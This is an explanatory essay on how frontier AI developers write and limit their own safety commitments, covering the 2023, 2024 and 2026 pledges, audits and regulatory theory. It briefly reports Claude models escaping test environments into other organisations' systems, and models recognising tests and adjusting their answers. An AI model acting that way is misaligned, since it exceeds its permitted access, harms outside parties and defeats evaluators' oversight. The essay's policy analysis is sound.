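# Self-defined governance commitments by AI developers and how far their reforms reach

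## What AI developers promise and how they set the limits of a promise

Self-defined commitments are public promises about safety or oversight that AI developers write themselves and can change. A developer may promise to test whether new models could help someone build biological weapons, to protect the files that hold a trained model, to let outsiders examine its safeguards, or to withhold a product that fails a test. Most promises about severe risks come from frontier developers, the few companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

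Much of federal AI policy in the United States has relied on such promises. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) recounts how Presidents Biden and Trump both brokered voluntary agreements with the companies. Meanwhile, several states passed their own laws, and Congress took up a bill called the FRONTIER Act. Developers also usually decide which of their practices to reform when something goes wrong.

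### The forms a commitment takes

Some commitments are joint pledges by several companies, usually with a government as host. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced a pledge by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.

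A safety framework is a document in which a single developer sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level, known as a threshold. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are well-known examples. The developer writes the document, picks the thresholds, runs most of the tests and issues a new version when it sees fit.

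Developers also promise oversight by a committee of the board of directors. How far this oversight reaches depends on which reports the directors receive and what they have the authority to order.

The last form is the reform plan that follows an incident. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. After such an incident, a company may publish an account of the cause and a list of changes. The cause it identifies limits what those changes cover. If the company blames a badly configured test network, the plan will deal with test networks and may never address who approved the test.

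### Scope and depth

Such different promises can be compared by their scope and depth. Scope is the range of risks, models, stages of development and decisions that a commitment covers. Depth is how far a reform changes what an organisation does. The shallowest reforms change only a company's wording. Deeper ones change procedures and resources, such as who runs a test and with how many staff, and the deepest change who has the power to decide.

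Oversight by a board committee can be a reform at any of these depths. A company might rename an existing committee and add "safety" to its charter. It might instead give the committee a budget, its own advisers and a fixed schedule of reports. Or it might let the committee stop a release over the chief executive's objection. In each case, the company could truthfully announce that independent directors now oversee safety.

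Scope and depth vary separately. A pledge to "consider all relevant risks" is about as broad as a promise can be but may change nothing, whereas a rule that lets an outside laboratory veto models that help design pathogens would be narrow but very deep. A promise adds neither scope nor depth if the company already does what it promises. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the signatories had already taken some of the steps in the 2026 Accord in some form or promised them earlier.

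### The choices that fix scope

Whoever drafts a commitment first has to choose which risks it will cover. In the 2023 pledge, the companies gave priority to cybersecurity and biosecurity. They also promised to protect model weights, the numerical files that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy, and to develop ways of identifying AI-generated material, but only sound and images. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien pointed out that this left out text-based disinformation, though they could not tell whether technical difficulty or politics explained the gap.

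The choice of which models a promise covers can matter more. The 2023 pledge applied to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If "current" means July 2023, almost every later flagship model is covered. If it means the day of each release, the pledge never applies to a company that always trails slightly behind the leader. The full text listed products on the market that summer, including GPT-4, which favours the first reading. Under either reading, the pledge did not cover a model that only matched those products, however dangerous a particular use of it might be.

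Developers can also limit a promise to certain stages of a model's development. A promise that applies only from public release doesn't cover the months before it, when the developer trains and tests the model and may have its own staff use it. Anthropic's four incidents began in test environments and involved no product launch. In Seoul the companies went further than in 2023 and promised to assess risks across a model's whole life, though they added the words "as appropriate" for the period before and during training.

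A commitment also needs a trigger, the condition under which the duty applies. In the Seoul commitments, each company sets a threshold at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and promises not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risk below that threshold. The promise is strong, but the trigger is flexible because the companies set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments and others they trust. The 2023 pledge had no comparable trigger. The companies promised "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, but Ee and O'Brien found nothing explicit on how the results would affect a decision to release. The pledge did not require senior managers to see the results before approving a launch. The companies also promised to release model weights "only when intended", which rules out accidental release but allows any deliberate release.

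Terms such as "adequate" and "severe" are open to interpretation, so whoever judges compliance can narrow or widen a commitment without changing its wording. Under a safety framework, the developer is normally the judge. The Seoul signatories promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in the process.

A developer's power to amend its commitments matters for the same reason. It can remove a duty from its own framework and reissue it. A waiver clause can have a similar effect in individual cases, for instance by letting executives relax a safeguard once a competitor has launched a comparable model. Joint pledges are harder to rewrite, but a signatory that stops honouring one loses little beyond its reputation.

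| | White House commitments, July 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | White House Accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 7 companies | 16 companies | 6 companies |
| Models | More powerful than the frontier of the time | Frontier models and systems | Frontier models |
| Risks | Cyber and biological risks, theft of weights, unmarked AI sound and images | Severe risks, with thresholds each company sets | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways |
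| Stage | Mainly before release | Whole life of the model, training "as appropriate" | Training and deployment |
| Promise to stop | No | Yes, above the company's own threshold | No |
| Who checks | Nobody named | The company, with outsiders if it involves them | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee |

### The White House Accord of 2026

The Accord is a single page of text with a page of signatures. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos were also at the White House that day but did not sign. Microsoft and Amazon had both joined the 2023 pledge.

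The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. The second is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure staff fix any faults. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls. The fourth is a committee of independent directors that receives reports from the other three layers and must ensure that the company remedies the problems they find.

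In the first layer, the companies promised to "monitor" cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They promised to "ensure" that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, a danger that had just embarrassed three of the signatories. The second promise is stricter and far harder to keep because it commits the companies to a result.

The audit is also limited because the internal team and the outside auditor both assess whether controls are "operating as intended", and the developer decides what is intended. If a company builds a filter meant to block nine in ten requests for help with nerve agents, an auditor who confirms that it does can write a clean report without judging whether nine in ten is good enough. Common standards could supply an outside measure. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to write some, although Crowell & Moring warned that such meetings may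 raise antitrust concerns.

The Accord specifies almost nothing about the auditor. National Law Review noted that it includes no auditor qualifications, independence standard, testing method, reporting requirements or duty to publish the results. The government neither selects nor approves the auditor. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, likewise found no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The public may therefore have to rely on a company's own statement that it passed. The Accord also doesn't specify what the board committee must do when it learns of a serious problem, so a company can decide almost freely how thorough to make the fourth layer.

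Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator might agree to a narrow brief, find nothing wrong within it and issue a favourable report that customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Another might review controls it helped to design. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the gaps she describes match those in National Law Review's list.

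It is also unclear how firmly the Accord binds anyone. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, noted that the document has no legal weight and describes its four layers as things companies "should" implement. Near the end of the Accord, however, the signatories declare that each of their companies is "committed to doing this", whether or not any law requires it. The more natural reading is that the six made a promise for their own companies and a recommendation to all others. How many companies the recommendation applies to depends on the phrase "training and deploying frontier models", because, as Crowell & Moring observed, few companies train such models and many deploy them.

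Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee the enterprise, but the text assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance and sets no penalty. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing a White House statement, reported that the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December 2026 and agreed dates with them. By 31 December 2026, each company was to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls were due by 31 January 2027, and the companies would "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same day to review compliance.

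The word "hire" suggests that the company under audit picks the auditor, and presumably pays it. Dates make it easier to check whether a company has kept a commitment, but they do not expand what the company has committed to do. The milestones in CNA's report include no test of the auditor's independence and no list of what the auditor must examine.

### One promise, three words

The effect of wording is easiest to see in a short promise, such as "We test models for dangerous capabilities before release". A developer might sell a flagship model and a smaller, cheaper version, and keep a third model for its own engineers. Each model might help somebody make a pathogen or break into a computer network, which gives six combinations of model and danger.

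As worded, the promise covers four of the six cases, because the developer never releases the engineers' model. Changing "release" to "use" would extend it to all six. Also changing "dangerous" to "biological" would exclude the network intrusions and leave three. If "models" were also changed to "flagships", the promise would cover only the flagship's usefulness for making pathogens.

| Wording | Combinations covered |
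|---|---|
| We test models for dangerous capabilities before release | 4 of 6 |
| We test models for dangerous capabilities before use | 6 of 6 |
| We test models for biological capabilities before use | 3 of 6 |
| We test flagships for biological capabilities before use | 1 of 6 |

Each version has eight words, and a reader could easily mistake the last for the first. Even the widest version leaves a lot out. A "test" may be an afternoon with a questionnaire or several weeks with specialists. The developer may test an early version of the model and then keep training it, a possibility that Ee and O'Brien raised about the 2023 pledge. The developer promises only to test, so it has no obligation to act on a bad result. Testing is also a use of the model, so a promise about what happens "before use" does nothing to make the testing itself safe, and the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI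 arose during testing.

### Where the views part

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that developers choose the limits of their own promises. They disagree about what follows from it, and much of the disagreement concerns four questions. The first is whether developers keep the commitments they write, since a narrow promise that a company honours may protect people better than a broad one it neglects. The second is whether developers who revise a commitment extend it as they learn more or drop the parts that have become burdensome. The third is whether outside review changes how a company allocates resources and makes decisions, or mostly certifies what the company had already chosen to do. The fourth is whether legal duties add risks and stages of development that companies would otherwise leave out, or write into law the scope companies had already picked.

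## The case for letting developers write their own commitments

Supporters of letting developers write their own commitments give four main reasons. Developers know their systems better than anyone else. They can revise a rule in weeks, while a legislature may need years. If several companies write different rules, the field can learn which ones work. And a company's public promises may be enforceable under consumer-protection law. Each reason depends on a further premise about how companies behave. Few supporters want self-defined commitments to be the only safeguard.

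### Knowledge, speed and experiment

The argument from expertise is much older than the AI industry. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei calls it "Hayekian", after the economist Friedrich Hayek. Regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. A developer's engineers have watched a model during months of training and know which safeguards users get around. Government may struggle to catch up. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), industry insiders doubt that the federal centre that evaluates AI models has enough expertise or money to examine the most advanced ones. A bigger budget could narrow that gap. The argument also assumes that developers will act on what they know even when doing so is expensive, but an engineer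 who finds a fault is also well placed to conceal it.

Amodei argues that AI could go from a toy to a world-changing technology in the years Congress may take to pass a law. Drawing on Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy, he writes that when a company fixes a list of safety requirements in advance, ones that barely matter can take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. The 95% figure is illustrative. A company can rewrite such a list much more easily than a legislature can. The example also slightly weakens the argument from expertise, since Anthropic's own staff guessed wrong about what would matter.

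A company that can quickly replace a bad rule can also quickly drop a good one, so the argument from speed assumes that companies revise their rules as the risk changes. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, accept that companies may write their own standards but want them to be "beyond the company's power to change out of day-to-day convenience". Both are members of the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 to review its decisions about social media posts. A developer could meet their demand by giving notice before it weakens a rule, though this would slow its revisions somewhat.

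The case for letting developers experiment is that nobody has shown whether they should halt work when a model reaches a certain test score, when training uses a certain amount of computing power, or when a panel of specialists becomes worried. If companies try different triggers, others can copy the best, whereas a single statute might settle on a poor one. But this works only if companies publish enough for others to compare their frameworks and somebody can tell which did better. Catastrophes are rare, so a framework that has prevented one may look the same as a framework that has never faced a serious danger. ETV Bharat reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint body to set benchmarks for their public safety commitments. Common benchmarks would make comparison easier, though they might also make the frameworks more alike.

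### Management-based regulation

The most developed theory behind these arguments comes from research on food processors and chemical plants. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) studied laws that require firms to plan their own controls. A government that wants cleaner meat could make every plant install the same equipment, which is technology-based regulation. It could limit the bacteria in the finished product, which is performance-based regulation. Or it could use management-based regulation and require each plant to work out where contamination might enter, set a limit at each point, monitor the limits and correct any failure. The United States adopted this last approach for meat and poultry in the late 1990s.

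Coglianese and Lazer argued that when firms write their own rules, the people who know most about the risks choose the controls, managers are more willing to follow rules they helped write, and firms have room to find better solutions. They recommended this approach where the government cannot easily measure the result it wants and where firms differ too much, or change too fast, for a uniform technical rule.

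Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions. Nobody can directly measure how likely a model is to help cause an epidemic, and developers keep changing how they train models. Coglianese and Lazer warned that approving every plan in advance becomes too expensive when there are many sites for each inspector. The federal rule on chemical accidents covered more than 25,000 sites, but there are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could plausibly read each safety framework before it took effect.

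Management-based regulation is still regulation, because the law requires the plan and usually penalises a firm that neglects it. Coglianese and Lazer used a simple model to explain why. A firm first decides whether to pay the cost of planning, C. Only after planning does it learn M, its net gain from carrying out the plan, which may be negative. Without regulation, the firm plans if the gain it expects, E(M), is greater than C, and carries out the plan if M is greater than zero. With penalties, a plan that would lose the firm $1 million is worth carrying out if the expected penalty for neglecting it is $2 million.

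| Does planning pay the firm? | Does carrying out the plan pay the firm? | What the state must enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Planning |
| Yes | No | Carrying out the plan |
| No | No | Both |

A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals relied on the situation in the second row of the table. It required firms to look for ways to use less of the chemicals but let them ignore what they found, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey still made at least some of the changes. Coglianese and Lazer thought the situation in the last row was probably the most common. Purely voluntary commitments are enough only in the first row's situation, and even there they expected some firms to "have their cake and pollute too". In *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, Coglianese and Nash also describe a system in which firms regulate themselves while the government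 keeps the power to judge whether they do it adequately. The theory therefore supports letting developers draft their own controls, provided somebody else can penalise them for writing a poor plan or neglecting the plan they wrote.

The model also shows how a duty to act can discourage a firm from looking for problems. In one of the article's examples, a firm sees a 10% chance that a study will save it $1 million, so the study's expected value is $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that the study reveals a hazard the regulator will make the firm spend $2 million to fix, the expected value falls to minus $100,000, and the firm is better off not running the study. An AI developer has a similar reason to avoid a test if a bad result would force it to delay a profitable model. A promise to act on test results is therefore weak unless the developer also firmly commits to running the tests.

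Early results from meat and poultry plants were mixed. Federal reviewers examined 47 plants in 2000 and 2001, fewer than 1% of the total, and found significant violations in 44, of which 42 had incomplete hazard analyses. Although the law required these firms to have plans, most had drawn the scope too narrowly. Yet Salmonella in the meat the government sampled fell by about 10% to 60%, depending on the product. The government had set limits on Salmonella at the same time, so the plans may not account for the whole decline.

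### Three versions of the case

Mark Zuckerberg's version of the case relies least on government. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that in September 2026, days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down together, Zuckerberg wrote on X that every lab has the responsibility, incentive and ability to develop its models at a safe pace. His reasons, quoted in Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026), are that customers "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" and that labs face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He added that Meta had delayed Muse, its personal AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security, without asking competitors to do the same.

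The delay is evidence that a company can slow down alone. But a personal agent handles its user's affairs, so a faulty one would hurt Meta's customers first. Customers have less reason to object to a model that helps one of them harm strangers. They may also like a product that is bad for them. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, notes that Meta had recently agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by American states that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Legal claims can be expensive for a company, but customer choice offers little protection against a product whose alleged fault is that people cannot stop using it.

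In his August 2026 essay for Meta, *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg accepts some oversight, although ETV Bharat describes the company as opposed to oversight by any private or public body. He announced that Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them, and he thought an industry-wide version "would be helpful". He also proposed that developers share unfinished models with the government. He opposed a rigid review timetable because he believed that even a month's delay could make the United States lose its lead. In September he signed the Accord, whose signatories agreed to write common standards. He therefore objects mainly to a collective slowdown and to reviews that delay releases.

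Giving directors power over releases would formally be a deep reform, but Zuckerberg acknowledges that he controls Meta as its founder, and a controlling founder can normally replace directors who disagree with him.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the Accord largely because it distrusts government licensing. Its analysts like the freedom to choose an auditor who needs no state licence, and they expect audits to find faults before anyone is hurt. They go too far in claiming that the audits assure the public of "the highest standards of care", since auditors under the Accord check only whether controls work as the company intended.

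Cato's analysts also find gaps in the Accord. They ask whether a clean audit would protect a company from legal action and who would decide whether its controls are "robust." They point out that a new developer could decline to sign, and that smaller firms had no say in rules that courts might later treat as the industry standard. They worry most that the Accord doesn't limit how officials may punish a company that falls short.

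Amodei supports self-governance more conditionally. Yoshino and Lemos summarise his essay as a case for both legislation, which is essential but slow, and self-governance, which is "more nimble". That is a fair reading of his footnote on voluntary frameworks, but in the main text he values company governance chiefly as a check on corporate power. He thinks it made sense in 2023 and 2024, when the risks were hard to define, to require developers to disclose their safety procedures without dictating them. He no longer thinks a developer's own commitments are enough, at least for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. For these four risks, he wants compulsory testing by qualified third parties, with government power to block a release.

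### Whether the law can enforce a promise

Hopes of enforcing self-defined commitments rest on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law. Cato's analysts suggest that because the commitments were made publicly, the FTC could punish signatories that break them. The law bars deceptive business practices, and to prove deception the FTC generally has to identify a claim and show that it was false or misleading and would have mattered to customers.

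Suppose one developer promises "robust internal controls", while a competitor promises that an outside laboratory will test every model for at least ten working days before release. Each then releases a model that helps a criminal break into a hospital's network. The first developer can document its controls and argue that they were robust by the standards of the day. If the competitor allowed only six days of testing, the laboratory's invoice would prove that it broke its promise. The competitor made the more useful promise but faces the stronger legal claim, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to leave the number of days out of its next commitment.

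The deadlines agreed under the Accord are precise enough to check, but its main duties are much vaguer. Self-defined commitments are attractive because they are flexible, but this also makes them harder to enforce, since a developer that can revise its framework in weeks could openly withdraw a promise before breaking it. It may also be difficult to show that a promise about testing unreleased models influenced anyone's decision to buy a product.

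Vagueness is also risky for companies. Cato's analysts fear that officials could use the Accord's loose terms to impose sanctions with little justification, including export controls that amount to a ban. A company that promised only "robust" controls would have no clear text to prove it had complied.

Defenders of self-defined commitments can also reply that the FTC is not the only audience for them. A bank that buys an AI agent will want to know exactly what the developer tested and who pays if the agent empties an account. An insurer cannot easily set a premium based on a promise that the agent is "robust". Staff need a definite rule to cite when a manager is in a hurry, and investors want to know what might delay a product. All of them have reasons to ask for precise commitments, and a developer that refuses may lose customers, insurance, staff or investment.

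Customers and insurers can often get precise commitments in private, through contracts, insurance policies and internal manuals, while the public promise stays vague. They also have most reason to press for precision where they could suffer a loss themselves or trace one to the developer. Coglianese and Lazer observed that a food company known to make people ill will not stay in business long, but contamination is hard to trace to a particular plant, so firms still spend too little on preventing it. It could be equally hard to establish which model, if any, had helped someone design a pathogen. Customers and insurers are therefore likely to demand precise promises about leaked data and faulty payments well before they demand them about biological weapons.

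## The case that self-set reforms leave costly practices alone

Critics of self-defined commitments argue that a company choosing its own reforms will start with those that are cheap or that outsiders will notice, and may never get to the rest. This argument does not require that developers lie. A developer whose AI agent escapes from a test network can publish a report within weeks and repair the network for little money. Delaying a product, or letting a safety team halt a training run, would cost far more, and few outsiders would ever learn whether the safety team had that power.

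### Gaps between policy, practice and results

Sociologists use the word decoupling for a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what its staff do. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and that having them brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival. To keep that legitimacy, organisations relax their internal coordination and control, and daily work stops matching the formal structures. A safety framework could be decoupled in the same way. Customers, legislators and job applicants expect a frontier developer to have one, so the developer gains from publishing it before anyone has followed it.

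In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) divided decoupling into two forms. In policy–practice decoupling, the familiar form, a company doesn't follow its own policy. For example, its framework might require specialists to test every model, but the company releases one they never saw. In means–ends decoupling, the company follows its policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. A developer might run every test it promised, even if those tests reveal little about whether the model could help a terrorist.

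Bromley and Powell consider means–ends decoupling the more common and more consequential form today. It arises where it is hard to tell whether an activity produces the intended result, as with much AI safety testing. They expect it to make organisations more complicated, keep them perpetually reforming and divert resources from their main goals. An inspector could catch an untested model by comparing release dates with test records, but would pass a developer that diligently ran useless tests. Stricter record-keeping might make matters worse if specialists spent their time documenting old tests instead of devising better ones.

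Neither form has to be deliberate. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressures let practice diverge from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned. At an AI developer, a security team might write a rule that a research team never hears about. Better coordination could close that gap, but if an executive ignores the rule on purpose, some penalty is needed.

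### Vague duties and schemes without sanctions

Vague wording allows a company to comply on paper. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* describes a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman about American civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define discrimination, so employers had to work out what it meant and measure their own compliance. An employer could open an equal opportunity office and write a grievance procedure, then hire and promote much as before. This is symbolic compliance, in which an organization sets up structures that make it look compliant instead of achieving what the law was meant to achieve.

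A signatory to the White House Accord can likewise form the bodies it promised without giving them the staff or authority to change a release. Edelman's case involved a statute that courts enforced, so turning a vague promise into a vague law would not prevent this.

The effect of a shared scheme also depends on which companies join. Jennifer Nash observed that trade associations have begun to regulate their members' environmental practices only in industries that the public distrusts or considers unsafe. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, compares membership in such an industry to insurance, because after an accident a member can cite the scheme's rules as evidence that it took reasonable care. If nobody screens applicants, the companies most likely to need that defence have the most to gain from joining, which economists call adverse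 selection. Lenox cites studies showing that dirtier firms were generally more likely to join Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's voluntary programme. After joining, companies may invest less in safety because the scheme already protects their reputation, which is known as moral hazard.

Penalties could discourage both, but a voluntary scheme has few to use. Lenox notes that a member can escape punishment by leaving, that fines may raise antitrust concerns, and that trade associations need their members' support to survive. He doubts that shaming alone is enough. The safety standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would face the same difficulties. It would have no government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

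Adverse selection may matter less among frontier developers, because there are too few of them for a poor performer to go unnoticed. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign the Accord, but that doesn't show that they were more careful than the six signatories. A fair test would compare the companies' safety records from before the signing. Still, joining requires almost nothing of a developer when each member sets its own thresholds. A careless developer would have more reason to stay out if all members had to pass a demanding test.

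### Offering just enough to forestall a law

Lenox names the threat of government regulation as the most obvious pressure on an industry to regulate itself. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, working paper 1998, journal article 2000) models how much polluting firms must offer to remove that threat. The firms first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then observe the cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. Because lobbying is expensive, consumers will settle for somewhat less than a law would give them, and the firms can offer exactly that much.

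A much simpler version with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Suppose that a law would require r safety measures, that each missing measure costs the public b, and that campaigning for the law costs k. If a firm voluntarily adopts s measures, the law would add r − s more, worth b(r − s) to the public. The public campaigns only if this gain is greater than k. The firm can therefore prevent the campaign by offering

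s = r − k/b

If there are 10 possible measures (r = 10), each worth 2 to the public (b = 2), and a campaign costs 8 (k = 8), the firm offers 6 measures. The public would gain 8 from the other four, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so it has no reason to start one. If deadlock in the legislature raises k to 14, the firm offers only 3 measures, and once k reaches 20 it offers none, even though the danger and the value of each measure haven't changed.

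Deadlock might instead reduce a campaign's chance of success. If k stays at 8 but the campaign has only a 50% chance of producing a law, the public's expected gain from each missing measure falls from 2 to 1. The firm then needs to offer only 2 measures.

Forestalling a law does not always harm the public. In the first example, the public does as well with six voluntary measures as it would by paying 8 to secure all ten. In their full model, Maxwell and colleagues found that firms and consumers could both gain by avoiding an expensive political fight, provided that lobbying by one side doesn't greatly change how effective the other side's lobbying is. They also found that firms acting together can forestall a law in some cases where each firm acting alone would leave the effort to its rivals, which supports joint pledges. However, Maxwell and colleagues compared voluntary action with the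 law that lobbying would produce, and they expect that law to demand less than would be best for society when consumers outnumber firms.

The evidence comes from releases of toxic chemicals. From 1987, a federal law required American factories to report their releases of several hundred chemicals, and the government published the figures. Total releases of 17 chemicals that the government did not otherwise regulate fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. States with more conservation-group members per person had lower releases relative to industrial output. Between 1991 and 1994, after the government asked firms to cut releases of the 17 chemicals voluntarily, those releases fell by 42%, while releases of the other chemicals on the list fell by 22%.

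Maxwell and colleagues think that publication made it easier for citizens to inform themselves and organise (a fall in k in the simplified version), so firms had to do more to keep citizens from campaigning. They acknowledge that they cannot measure the effect precisely, because nobody had collected the figures before 1987.

The model fits AI less well because it assumes that voluntary measures are binding. A factory that has installed cleaner machinery will probably keep using it, but a developer can withdraw a safety framework once a bill has failed. A well-informed public should therefore give a framework less credit than a measure that is expensive to reverse. Developers also differ in what they want from government. Amodei has called for compulsory testing, which a company trying to avoid all regulation would be unlikely to do, though it might support one law to head off a stricter one.

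### Measures that outsiders cannot see

Suppose that outsiders can check only six of the ten measures in the first example, by reading documents such as a safety framework, a test report or an incident notice. The other four might include limits on which employees can copy the model weights and monitoring of models that only the company's staff use.

The firm needs credit for six measures to avoid a public campaign. If it adopted four visible measures and two hidden ones, a sceptical public would count only the visible four, estimate its own loss at 12 and campaign, since a campaign costs only 8. The firm therefore adopts all six visible measures and leaves out the hidden ones, except any that pay for themselves. A trusting public would do even worse, because the firm could announce all four hidden measures without carrying them out, adopt two visible ones and receive credit for six.

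An auditor who can check all ten measures lets the firm earn credit for the four hidden ones. But the firm still needs only six measures, so it will choose the cheapest six. If the hidden measures are the four most expensive, its choice does not change. The auditor has more effect if the findings also make campaigning cheaper by showing the public what is missing. If k falls to 4, the firm must offer eight measures, including at least two hidden ones.

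| Cost of campaigning (k) | Who can check the hidden measures | Measures needed | What the firm adopts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nobody | 6 | All six visible measures |
| 14 | Nobody | 3 | The cheapest three visible measures |
| 8 | An auditor | 6 | The cheapest six of all ten |
| 4 | An auditor | 8 | The cheapest eight of all ten, at least two of them hidden |

An auditor who looked only at the six visible measures would add nothing, so the value of an audit depends heavily on what the auditor may examine, which the Accord does not specify. Similarly, the example assumes that a law would secure all ten measures, but a law without inspectors could enforce only the six visible ones. Then r would be 6, and the firm could forestall the law with two measures.

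### When developers define the risk, the test and the verdict

Publishing more information may not be enough if the developer decides what the information means. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rated six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of six criteria from political theory. The arrangements included American medical device regulation, the EU's AI Act and frontier developers' voluntary commitments. The voluntary commitments did worst, with failing ratings on legitimacy, accountability, resilience and protection against arbitrary power, and strained ratings on the other two.

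Rost calls the commitments self-referential because developers define what safety means, test whether they have achieved it and interpret the results. If a company keeps a simple product's workings secret, a court can order it to disclose them and an expert can judge the product. An AI developer, however, could publish a full test report and still leave readers relying on the developer's definition of danger and its conclusions.

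The factories in the study by Maxwell and colleagues also reported on themselves, but federal law determined which factories had to report and on which chemicals, so citizens could compare one factory with another. Disclosure may therefore help more when someone other than the company chooses what it must disclose.

The ratings are one analyst's judgments, which Rost offers as hypotheses. The voluntary commitments also govern the most capable systems in the sample, so the comparison cannot show whether the poor ratings result from self-government or from the difficulty of evaluating such systems. Rost overstates the case by writing that developers' reports have no external verification, since the same paper describes some developers giving the UK's AI Security Institute access to models before release. However, that access depended on the developers' consent, and the institute could not block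 a release.

### Other reasons for a narrow commitment

A developer may leave out a risk because nobody knows how to test for it. Rost notes that a test can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models also recognise tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjust their answers. A threshold that can't be reliably measured would give the public false confidence, so a developer might reasonably wait until the science improves.

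Security can justify some secrecy. A company that explained exactly how it protects its model weights would help thieves, and a detailed report on a biological weapons test might help someone build such a weapon. But security concerns explain a lack of published detail better than they explain a narrow promise, because a developer can commit to a demanding security standard without revealing how it meets it.

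Developers also have limited staff and should address the worst dangers first. A company that tests for help with biological weapons before it tests for disinformation may have its priorities right. Developers should consider cost too, because the money for one expensive measure might pay for several cheaper ones that together prevent more harm. Skipping an expensive measure is therefore weak evidence that a developer was avoiding a necessary expense.

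All three explanations can overlap with avoidance. The science will remain immature if the companies with the models and the money don't pay for research. Managers can cite security to withhold test results that are merely embarrassing. A company that ranks its risks may avoid studying one that would be expensive to fix, as Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts, and then rank it low for lack of evidence.

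### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The explanations lead to different predictions about how a developer will behave.

| Explanation for a gap | What it predicts | What would suggest avoidance of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Immature science | The developer funds research and adopts a reliable test soon after one becomes available | It adopts cheap tests quickly but ignores expensive ones that are equally reliable |
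| Security | Reviewers bound by confidentiality can see what the public cannot | It also refuses confidential review, or withholds facts of no use to an attacker, such as whether it met a deadline |
| Sensible priorities | A ranking by harm prevented for the money, written in advance, matches the order of the reforms | Reforms that attract publicity or spare the release schedule repeatedly jump the queue |

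The most informative comparison would be between two measures that prevent similar amounts of harm, rest on equally good science and are equally safe to disclose, but one of which costs much more because it delays releases. Choosing the cheaper measure once could be sensible. If developers never adopted the expensive one later, even when the harm it would prevent clearly outweighed the delay, the more likely explanation would be that they were avoiding the cost.

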